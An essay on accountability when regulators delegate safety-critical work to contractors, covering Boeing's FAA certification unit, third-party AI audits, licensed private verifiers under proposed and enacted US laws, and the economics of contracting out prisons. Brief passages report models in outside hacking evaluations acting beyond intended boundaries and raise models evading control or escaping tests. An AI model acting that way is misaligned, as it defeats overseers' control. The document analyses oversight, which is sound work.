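# Accountability when regulators set the rules and contractors run safety-critical functions

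## Regulators, contractors and what it means to hold them accountable

Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued the airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The certificate, which is the last step in production, confirms that an aircraft is safe to operate. The people who issue it work in a unit inside Boeing that represents the FAA. The FAA took this task away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems (FAA 2026). From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some of the aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA handed back the rest after eight months in which its findings about quality were comparable to Boeing's.

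In many fields, a public body, the regulator, sets safety rules and can penalise those who break them, while outside organisations inspect, certify or run the things the rules cover. Here, "contractor" means any outside organisation that performs such a regulated function, whoever pays it, so Boeing is a contractor when it signs certificates for the FAA. The arrangement matters most where the function is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can kill or injure people or cause very large losses. It is now spreading to artificial intelligence. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a new Illinois law will require large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to hire a third party every year from 1 January 2028 to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

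Regulators delegate mainly because they cannot do all the work with the staff they have. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2011), the watchdog for the US Department of Transportation, acknowledged that FAA employees cannot oversee every facet of aviation. The law therefore lets the agency delegate functions such as approving new designs to private people and organisations. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) found that about 80 organisations held that authority, and that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions on its own aircraft. According to MPR News' *Not just airplanes* (2019), the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need nearly $2 billion and 10,000 new employees to stop relying on manufacturers' own tests.

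Money alone might not be enough, because the firms have much of the expertise. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* pointed out that the FAA has struggled to attract and keep engineers whom companies like Boeing can pay more. AI has a similar shortage. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss model could become if a malicious user retrained it, it asked outsiders to review its methods but not to repeat the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skills to run such tests. A shortage of government inspectors also quickly delays deliveries, because a finished aircraft stays on the ground until somebody signs its certificate.

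People who study regulation disagree about how worrying this delegation is. Peter Van Doren of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in the MPR News report that it went largely unnoticed because, with a few exceptions, it worked. James Goodwin of the left-leaning Center for Progressive Reform thought the public would be surprised, and maybe concerned, to learn how common it is. Van Doren's inference is weaker than it sounds, because bad inspection can also go unnoticed for a while, until a missed defect hurts someone.

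### Three forms of delegation

In the most familiar form, a firm hires an outside verifier to check whether it meets the rules. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, for instance, the US government required offshore well operators to hire independent third parties for safety checks. The Illinois auditors will also be verifiers, as would the private bodies that some reformers want governments to license to check AI systems.

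An outside operator runs the hazardous or protective activity itself, as when a company manages a nuclear site or maintains a railway for the state. A bad operator causes accidents directly, whereas a bad verifier lets through a danger that somebody else created, and nobody may find out for years.

The Boeing unit is an example of another arrangement, in which a firm's own staff act on the regulator's behalf. Other US agencies use it too. According to Brookings, a US Department of Agriculture rule gives slaughterhouse employees some parts of hog inspection that government workers used to do, and the Federal Railroad Administration allows self-certification of train conductors and engineers. Because the contractor and the firm under inspection are the same company, any independence has to come from rules that protect particular employees from their own managers.

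One organisation can have two of these roles at once. An evaluator, an outside body that tests an AI model or a developer's safety practices, is a verifier, but some of its tests are themselves hazardous. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside partners that were testing its models' hacking abilities. The test set-ups and controls had allowed the models to act beyond the intended boundaries. Some of these tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure what a model can do. An evaluator in that position is both checking OpenAI's product and operating something that could itself do damage.

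### What accountability requires

Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, from openness to courtesy. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, sought a testable definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

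Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens sides with those who require it, because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be fines, a ruined reputation or a veto over the actor's next decision, and they need not happen.

This definition excludes transparency and control, which are often mistaken for accountability. A company that posts a safety report on its website informs the public, but posting it gives no particular body the right to question the company. Whoever gives the orders or sets the pay can steer conduct in advance without ever asking for an explanation. The difference between control and accountability matters for contractors because a client that hires and pays its own inspector has a good deal of control over the inspector,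 whatever the legal rules on reporting.

Where a regulator does its own inspecting, one organisation handles all of Bovens's elements. The firm explains itself to the regulator's inspector, who asks questions and reaches a judgement, and the regulator imposes any penalty. Delegation divides these elements between organisations. Under the Illinois law, the developer will have to explain itself to an auditor, who will ask questions and judge in a report whether the developer has complied. The report goes to the developer, which, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, must within 30 days publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The auditor cannot fine anyone. Any legal penalty would have to come from the state, whose officials will not have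 questioned the developer and will receive a report that the developer has redacted.

Bovens would not call a split between investigation and enforcement a defect in itself. He observes that ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. This can work if each body passes on what it has learned and the last one has both the power and the will to act.

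Delegation also creates a second actor, the contractor, whose own conduct needs explaining. A careless auditor might have to answer to the client under their contract, to the regulator, to a professional association or to a court. Each applies its own standard, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The related problem of many hands arises after a disaster, when so many people have contributed to the outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. A forum can respond by holding accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Governments are used to holding the person at the top accountable, so the minister takes the blame for the department. This relies on a chain of command, which a contract interrupts. A minister can answer for inspectors who take the ministry's orders, but much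 less convincingly for the employees of a company that the inspected firm has hired.

### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

Most theories of regulation have two parties, a rule-maker and a rule-taker. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third between them, so that the chain runs from regulator (R) to intermediary (I) to target (T). A verifier is an intermediary, and its client is the target. The regulator uses an intermediary to supply something it lacks: staff, specialised knowledge, independence from the parties, or credibility with those who must accept the result. Intermediaries vary in how independent they are, and one that is independent on paper may depend on the target for its income.

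Real chains are often longer. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, enlists independent bodies to accredit the private auditors who monitor foreign food suppliers, so there are two intermediaries between the agency and the suppliers. Information also travels back along the chain, and each intermediary can filter it or add to it. More intermediaries do not guarantee more scrutiny. Accredited private auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before it caught fire in 2012.

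Economists and political scientists call the trouble in the first link a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, and the agent knows things the principal does not, chiefly what it found and how hard it looked. Suppose an honest inspection costs a verifier $10,000 and the penalty for faking one is $100,000. A verifier that cares only about money will fake inspections whenever it puts the chance of discovery below 10%. The regulator can raise that chance with back-checks, in which someone else repeats an inspection to test whether the first report was true, but only if it still has people who can recognise a bad report. Without them, it can still raise the penalty but will have little idea when to impose it.

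Brookings identified four conditions that make this worse: the firm gains by holding something back, the technology is hard to understand, the agency is short of staff, and the firm has political influence over the agency. On the first condition, some analysts have argued that aircraft makers have little to gain from skimping on safety, because crashes tend to come soon and investigators trace their causes thoroughly. Brookings judged that this argument did not hold for the 737 MAX. It is even weaker in fields such as pollution, where the harm from a mistake may take decades to appear and longer to trace to whoever caused it.

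A verifier paid by its client has two principals, which puts it in a more awkward position than the textbook agent. The regulator relies on it for the truth about the client, but the client signs the contract. The three-party model is useful here because the principal–agent account deals mostly with the link between regulator and contractor, and assumes that the contractor can manage the client. In practice, the relationship between contractor and client often decides the outcome.

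### Conflict of interest and capture

When a contractor fails, people often attribute it to a conflict of interest or to capture, and they tend to confuse the two. A conflict of interest is a stake that gives someone a reason to depart from the judgement their job requires. Capture occurs when a regulator or verifier comes to serve the firms it should be checking.

A conflict of interest lies in someone's position and is often visible in a contract before any work begins, whereas capture lies in conduct and takes a record of decisions to show. Either can occur without the other. A verifier that depends on its client's fees has a conflict of interest even if every report it writes is honest. A regulator whose staff have no financial stake may still be captured if they have learned everything they know about a technology from the company that sells it. Conflicts of interest also arise inside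 the regulator. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, pointed out to MPR News that an official may expect to take a job in the regulated industry in a few years.

Abbott and Levi-Faur use "capture" more broadly, for any domination of one party in the chain by another. Their definition covers a danger that the ordinary one leaves out, which is that contractors can capture regulators. Inspection firms prefer checking documents at a desk to visiting sites, because desk work is cheaper and easier to do consistently, so they press regulators for rules that an inspector can check on paper. Inspections then get worse even though nobody is favouring the client.

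These problems need different remedies. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result removes one conflict of interest, but the verifier still wants to be hired again next year. No rule about fees will help a regulator that has stopped forming its own judgments.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stressed in a later paper, *Enriching the RIT framework*, that much depends on how intermediaries are selected and who selects them. Four questions reveal most of the differences between arrangements: who chooses the contractor, who pays it, who receives its findings, and who can dismiss it. The first two show where the conflicts of interest lie. The last two bear directly on accountability, since a forum needs information before it can judge and some power to act afterwards.

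The answers for Boeing's unit come largely from Title 49 of the U.S. Code, and those for Illinois largely from the law firms' summaries, including McDermott's. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the McDermott summary, described the measure while it was still a bill. The last column follows the terms OpenAI published in November 2025.

| | Boeing unit that certifies aircraft for the FAA | Auditor of a large AI developer in Illinois, from 2028 | Evaluator that tests a model for OpenAI |
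|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | Boeing selects each member; the FAA must approve | The developer, subject to independence rules | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who pays it? | Boeing or a supplier, as employer | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | OpenAI offers money or credits, whatever the result; some evaluators decline |
| Who receives its findings? | Boeing keeps the records; the FAA inspects and audits | The developer in full; the public and state officials with redactions | OpenAI, which reviews and approves publications |
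| Who can dismiss it? | The FAA can rescind a member's approval at any time; Boeing controls the job | Presumably the developer, by hiring another auditor the next year | The published contract excerpts have no term on this; OpenAI controls access to unreleased models |

The regulator has the most formal power in the arrangement that looks the most compromised. Boeing picks the members of its unit, but the FAA can reject any of them and can later remove them for any reason it considers appropriate. A Boeing supervisor who interferes with their work is liable to a civil penalty. The evaluator in the last column is a separate organisation with its own name and reputation, but no regulator appears in that column.

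Evaluators can change some of these answers themselves. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Refusing company funding does not give METR full control over what it publishes. When it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft, which the company considered confidential. The reference was part of METR's account of how OpenAI had followed up on one of METR's recommendations. METR complied, disclosed the removal, and reported that its conclusions had not changed (METR, 2025).

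## The case for licensed private verifiers

OpenAI decides how much METR gets to see, and METR has no public authority to draw on when the two disagree. To change this, some reformers want governments to license outside verifiers and make developers hire one. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. They first published it in December 2019, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the full version. Clark has a stake in the rules because Anthropic would have to hire one of these verifiers.

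### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark start from what they call a technical deficit, which is that governments can say what they want from AI but cannot turn it into a specification. Rules for other products can be very precise. In Canada, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable rule defines "fair" or "robust" for AI developers, and statisticians have several measures of fairness that no system can satisfy at once. The EU's AI Act and the US government's voluntary risk framework call for companies to identify and reduce risks, but do not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

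Governments have mostly hoped that industry standards bodies would supply the detail, but so far these bodies have mainly produced procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company adopts objectives such as fairness and then assesses its impacts against them, but it still has to work out for itself what fairness requires.

Even a perfectly detailed industry standard would have a democratic deficit, because private bodies would be making political choices. Most people on the drafting committees work for companies that will use the standards, which the public usually has to pay to read. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies. They would object even if the committees were more open, because they don't think private bodies should make these choices at all.

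They accept private standards in some areas. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for riverboat steam boilers, which sometimes exploded. This didn't require a public vote because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Discrimination is different. An ISO report treats bias in AI as a matter of statistical measures, but elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to the public.

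Judging by the boiler example, the democratic argument seems stronger for some AI risks than for others. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help anyone build a biological weapon, so that risk is much like the boiler example. People can still disagree about how much legitimate biology a developer should block to reduce the risk, and how much doubt to tolerate in the tests. These questions are also political, but narrower than the question of what counts as discrimination.

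The remaining premise is that private companies are best placed to build the tools. Hadfield and Clark expect that overseeing AI will require AI, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions or searches data from self-driving cars for risky behaviour. They doubt that governments could develop it even if they could hire the engineers, because public bodies are bad at taking financial risks on unproven technology. AI companies already develop some of it, but to meet their own goals. So Hadfield and Clark want a separate industry, which investors would fund because the law would give it customers. They offer little evidence for this premise, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which they mention, is a government body whose job includes developing safety tests.

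### How the market would work

The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private organisations that could show their methods achieve it, and require every developer to hire one. Hadfield and Clark call these organisations private regulators, although they are contractors rather than public bodies. Unlike ordinary verifiers, private regulators could write their own rules, run their own monitoring software and, with the government's authorisation, fine their clients.

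The same verifier could hold licences in many countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven licensees that check whether facial recognition treats groups unequally. Some audit the training data, others run statistical tests on the finished system, and one convenes jury-like panels to judge test cases. A country that distrusts the panels can refuse to license that verifier. Companies that want to sell there then hire a different one, so countries don't have to agree on a common standard.

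Their most detailed example is red teaming to stop people from using AI models to create biological weapons. Red teamers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. The government announces when it expects to license red-teaming companies and sets a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a paid contract with one. The same requirement applies to developers who release their models for anyone to download.

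Nobody yet knows exactly how to test for this danger well, so the government starts with a general principle and a group of experts to apply it. The principle is roughly that a licensee's work should justify high confidence that a model's safeguards would stop even the best available attacks from getting it to make terrorists more capable of producing dangerous toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" and "best available" mean, give early guidance to likely applicants, and judge the first applications. They then re-examine the licensees often and, over time, replace parts of the principle with more specific requirements or numbers. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofits that now do this work either to raise much more from donors or to become companies and seek investors.

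In this example, the experts grade the testers' methods. Accident rates would let a government grade results directly, but biological attacks are too rare for that. The government has therefore not really set the kind of outcome the theory requires. Hiring experts to judge whether other experts are competent may be sensible, but it brings back the technical deficit inside the licensing office.

### Why quality is not supposed to vary

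Hadfield and Clark want developers to choose between licensees on cost and efficiency rather than quality. They reason that every licensee is good enough because the government sets the required outcomes and any organisation that fails to achieve them loses its licence.

Suppose the government requires a red team to find 90% of the weaknesses that officials have planted in a test model. One company finds 91% for $1 million, and another finds 99% for $2 million. Developers will hire the cheaper company, so the market doesn't reward red teams for exceeding the requirement. That may be fine if 90% was the right requirement. But if officials cannot tell 90% from 60%, a third company can win the business by finding 60% for $500,000.

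Hadfield and Clark therefore attach conditions. Officials must be able to measure whether verifiers achieve the outcomes, which requires the government to have its own technical staff. Verifiers must believe they could lose their licences. There must be enough verifiers to compete, and developers must be able to switch between them easily, although this also helps a developer avoid a strict one. Governments might need to limit market shares and watch for collusion.

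These conditions are hard to meet in frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to sustain a competitive market, because each licensee needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. A shortage of licensees also makes it harder to punish one. If there are only two, the official who must sign the order will know that revoking one licence gives the other licensee a monopoly.

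Licensing private verifiers is appealing partly because a government could supervise perhaps five or ten licensees instead of 1,000 AI companies. This advantage disappears for frontier models, which only a handful of companies develop, so the case for licensing in that case has to rest on the licensees' expertise and inventiveness.

Testing the most capable models is also expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate an attack involving models from the same family. OpenAI provided the access for free. Without free access, a new verifier would need a lot of money to do comparable work, and a verifier that accepts it depends on its client for access as well as fees.

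Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their scheme could fail, mainly if governments license the verifiers and then neglect to supervise them. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing as examples. They also worry that after a serious accident, legislators might start dictating methods in detail, and developers would stop taking the verifiers seriously.

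### Ball's voluntary bargain

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers who submit to a licensed private body would receive protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. The protection would cover only harm that results when other people misuse the developer's model.

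A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them, and audits those developers once a year. Certification protects a developer from tort claims over misuse by others, unless the developer has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can withdraw this protection if the developer stops complying. The commission periodically re-examines the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring a client's violations.

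Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to deal with misuse of a technology as general as AI. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes without higher reasoning, where someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. He asks whether that person, if they sell the water, should be liable for everything anyone does with intelligence from then on. Ball also worries that claimants will sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its share of the blame.

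The comparison with the phone company is imperfect because a phone company carries a fraudster's words, while an AI model may write them. Developers can also watch for illicit requests, and Ball himself lists this among the safeguards his system should encourage, but it is often impossible once they have released a model for download. Ball would still hold developers liable for what they do with their own models, for example if one escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

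The most original part of the proposal is a defence against lax certification. When the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But the rule also makes revocation harder, because an official who punishes one bad verifier has to expose several innocent companies to lawsuits, and those companies will all lobby against it.

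Ball's version deals mainly with the technical deficit. The private bodies write the standards, and the commission judges whether they are competent to do so. The scheme could start without specific targets, which lawmakers could add later, once there are data on actual harms. Joining is voluntary, so the scheme's reach also depends on how much developers fear tort claims, and a company that expects to win in court has little reason to join. Ball accepts this as a kind of market test between certification and existing law, although a careless developer that stays out can keep selling its models in the meantime.

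### Fathom's model

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a US nonprofit that has done much to turn these ideas into legislation. Fathom calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed IVOs compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. Separate organisations build the system, test it and set the standard. Fathom relies on philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

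Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and chief executive, argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that much of the demand for IVOs could come from existing institutions. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and governments and businesses could refuse to buy unverified systems. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to an IVO. This protection is weaker than Ball's immunity because a claimant could still rebut the presumption and win.

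Hadfield and Freedman also argue that only a government can set minimum requirements for everyone, and that voluntary standards bind only those who opt in. This counts against the opt-in version that Fathom promotes, which may be the most likely to pass but lets a developer determined to cut corners stay out.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed attempt to write the model into US law, would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It had not become law by 9 September, when OpenAI was still saying it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, according to CIO Dive.

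The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that has trained one would have to hire an IVO if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework, similar to the audit in Illinois. An IVO would have to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation and would have to review them at least every two years.

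The IVO deals with catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers help with weapons, crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. The duty extends to models that a developer uses only internally.

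To get a licence, an organisation submits a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out the organisation's tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections, how it will keep up with the technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary may license the organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

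The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on certain findings, including a misleading plan, a loss of independence, and obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and the developer failed to act. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems in writing. It might also encourage them to list many minor defects, so that they could point to the list later if something went wrong.

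The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which is a big improvement on Illinois, where the developer receives the full report and passes a redacted copy to the state. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer must send that opinion, with other findings, to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that look excessive.

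Because AI can change a lot in six months, the bill requires faster reports in some cases. An IVO must report within seven days if it concludes that one of its earlier favourable findings no longer holds. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO cannot stop anything itself, but the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

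The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time. Permitted reasons include investigating an accident, checking whether a developer has made the corrections, and reproducing earlier findings. The last amounts to a power to order a back-check, which would work best with a second IVO, but there may not be one with spare capacity. To monitor the market, the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are. It would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits.

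As written, this satisfies several of Hadfield and Clark's conditions, including a serious threat of losing the licence, but it falls short on measurable outcomes. Under its definition, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions because one values, say, faster drug discovery more highly. Regulations could narrow this discretion, and the Under Secretary must approve each IVO's methods. But unless the regulations are much more specific than the definition, private organisations will be the first to judge how much danger the public should accept, which is roughly what Hadfield and Clark set out to prevent.

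### California's voluntary law

California has already enacted a much weaker law on IVOs, SB 813, which began as a bill close to Ball's bargain. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. The state's attorney general would have designated these bodies.

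LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that a Senate committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025. The legislative session ran for two years, so the bill could return in January 2026. The Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the same day, and the governor signed it on 9 September.

The liability shield was removed from the bill. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June 2026 version, lists no immunity among the bill's provisions. That version's only provision on liability was that failing to meet one of the bill's standards would not by itself make a company liable. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also did not mention a shield when he described the signed law.

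The June version centred instead on a seven-member state commission that would set minimum and advanced safety standards. Fathom sponsored the bill, and several AI safety groups supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields concerned. This objection is fair, and very close to Hadfield and Clark's own point about the technical deficit. According to BSA, a software trade group, amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state standards. They also made clear that no developer has to hire an IVO to operate in California.

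The remaining provisions set up a system for recognising verifiers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The framework includes requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence, and working groups to help identify safety standards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify IVOs. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors.

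Hadfield and Clark's model needs a government that sets outcomes, licenses verifiers and makes developers hire them. California has kept only the licensing. Without a public standard, a buyer who sees an IVO's approval knows that a qualified organisation was satisfied, but not necessarily about what. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, but she still called the two laws a first step towards a system with more required audits. They may well be, since a state that wants to require audits later will need to know who can do them.

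Other states have committed themselves to even less. Connecticut has opted for a pilot and Virginia for a study.

### Can licensing keep facts out of politics?

Keller Scholl, a critic of the model, objects that licensing cannot keep facts out of politics. Officials help decide whether a verifier keeps its licence, so an official who dislikes a finding could use that power instead of disputing the finding. Verifiers know this, and a cautious one may soften a report without being asked.

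Freedman wants to keep some role for politics. He and Hadfield argue that most decisions about AI are choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation, and that only a government can make them on the public's behalf. A private standards body represents its members. In their words, the legitimacy of a public decision "cannot be borrowed, purchased, or self-declared." They want the government to choose the outcomes, say who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licences, while technical experts choose the methods and run the tests.

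As precedents, they cite FINRA, a private body that oversees thousands of US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the private organisation that manages internet names under authority delegated by the US government. These examples show that private expertise and public authority can work together for a long time. They are weaker evidence on Scholl's point, because a partnership can last for decades even if one side avoids displeasing the other.

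Freedman's division of labour works best when the government can state an outcome precisely. For example, a rule might allow a model to give usable help with a weapon in no more than one of 10,000 attempts. Politicians can debate that limit, and the verifier can count how often the model gives such help. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have to weigh benefits against catastrophic risks, which can't be done by counting. An incoming administration that cared more about competition with China could decide that IVOs had been exaggerating the risks, and treat this as a technical failing.

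US policy on AI has already changed this quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to develop guidance on red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to report their results to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Elected governments are entitled to change their priorities, as Freedman could fairly reply, but a verifier's estimate of what a model can do should not change with those priorities. It might if the verifier's licence depends on the new administration.

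The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this, because officials would have to make the licensing rules through a public process. But the bill's list of grounds for revoking a licence is not exhaustive, and some of the grounds leave officials a lot of discretion. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry but does not mention independence from the government. Perhaps the best safeguard is that state attorneys general, who come from both parties, could sign up to receive the IVOs' reports directly. That would make it much harder for a federal official to suppress an unwelcome finding, but federal officials would still decide who was licensed to produce future reports.

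## The case for keeping safety-critical functions in public hands

Hadfield, Clark, Ball and Fathom all want private organisations to do the checking. Other scholars think the state should do some work with its own staff, for two separate reasons. Economists worry that contractors have too much to gain from cutting corners. Some philosophers think that certain acts lose their authority when a private company performs them, even if it performs them well.

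### Why contractors cut too much

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents an influential model of the choice between public provision and contracting out, and applies it mainly to prisons. The model starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A government can specify how many meals a prison must serve, but it cannot list every situation in which a guard may use force. Whoever controls the prison decides anything the contract doesn't cover. A contractor can therefore make changes on its own, while a public manager needs the government's permission.

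In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)* to the public. The manager can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which adds *β(i)*, net of the improvement's running cost. Neither change breaks the contract. The government can see both changes but could not prove them in court, so the contract cannot include rewards or penalties for them. When the two sides need each other's agreement, they split the gain equally.

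If effort has a price in dollars, society wants the manager to continue until one more dollar of effort produces exactly one more dollar of net benefit. With a prime for the effect of a little more effort, the ideal is:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

A contractor instead chooses:

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The harm to quality, *b*, has dropped out. The contractor keeps whatever it saves and the public bears the harm, so the contractor cuts too much. It also improves too little, because the government pays for an improvement only after negotiating, which leaves the contractor with half the gain. A public manager chooses:

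(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the manager. The manager needs permission to make a cut, so the harm to quality counts again. But the manager gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can easily replace the manager, so public managers put too little effort into both kinds of idea.

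Suppose a prison manager could spend $100,000 worth of effort working out how to run the prison with fewer trained guards. This would save $500,000 but do $450,000 of harm, so it isn't worth the effort. With the same effort, the manager could also find a way to prevent fights that is worth $300,000 to the public. A contractor would do both, because it would keep the whole $500,000 from the staffing cut and get $150,000 for preventing fights. A public manager would get at most $25,000 for the staffing cut, so they wouldn't pursue it. For preventing fights, a public manager would get $150,000 if nobody else could carry out the idea (λ = 1), but only $75,000 if the government could get half the value without that manager (λ = ½).

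| Who runs the prison | Cuts trained staff? | Prevents fights? | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Yes | Yes | $150,000 |
| Public manager, λ = 1 | No | Yes | $200,000 |
| Public manager, λ = ½ | No | No | $0 |

The contractor does better than the poorly motivated public manager, even though one of its two ideas is harmful. That changes if the staffing cut does $5 million of harm, say by making a riot more likely. The contractor still gains $500,000 from the cut. If the government noticed, it would have to pay the contractor to reverse the cut. If it didn't notice, society would end up $4.4 million worse off.

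Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the saving, though they acknowledge that it might when guards are left untrained. For safety-critical functions, the cases where harm exceeds the saving matter most, because a small saving can lead to a very large loss. They also assume that the government can see quality fall, but when accidents are rare, it may see no sign of a decline for years.

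### When contracting out is better

Hart and colleagues favour contracting out when cutting costs does little harm to quality. Rubbish collection is an easy case, because using cheaper crews does little harm to the service. They also favour it for weapons, where innovation matters a great deal and a government can limit the harm from cost-cutting by writing performance requirements. They favour it too for work where there are few opportunities to cut costs and public managers have little reason to make improvements.

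Public provision does better than contracting when the harm from cutting costs is nearly as large as the savings, and either innovation is unimportant or public employees are about as motivated as contractors to innovate. Hart and colleagues think prisons probably meet these conditions, especially maximum-security prisons, where guards often control violence by threatening force. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government replaced the airlines' screening contractors with federal employees at most airports.

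The evidence on prisons was thin when they wrote. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public ones. The state still rated all three very highly. It gave the injury figures little weight because the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

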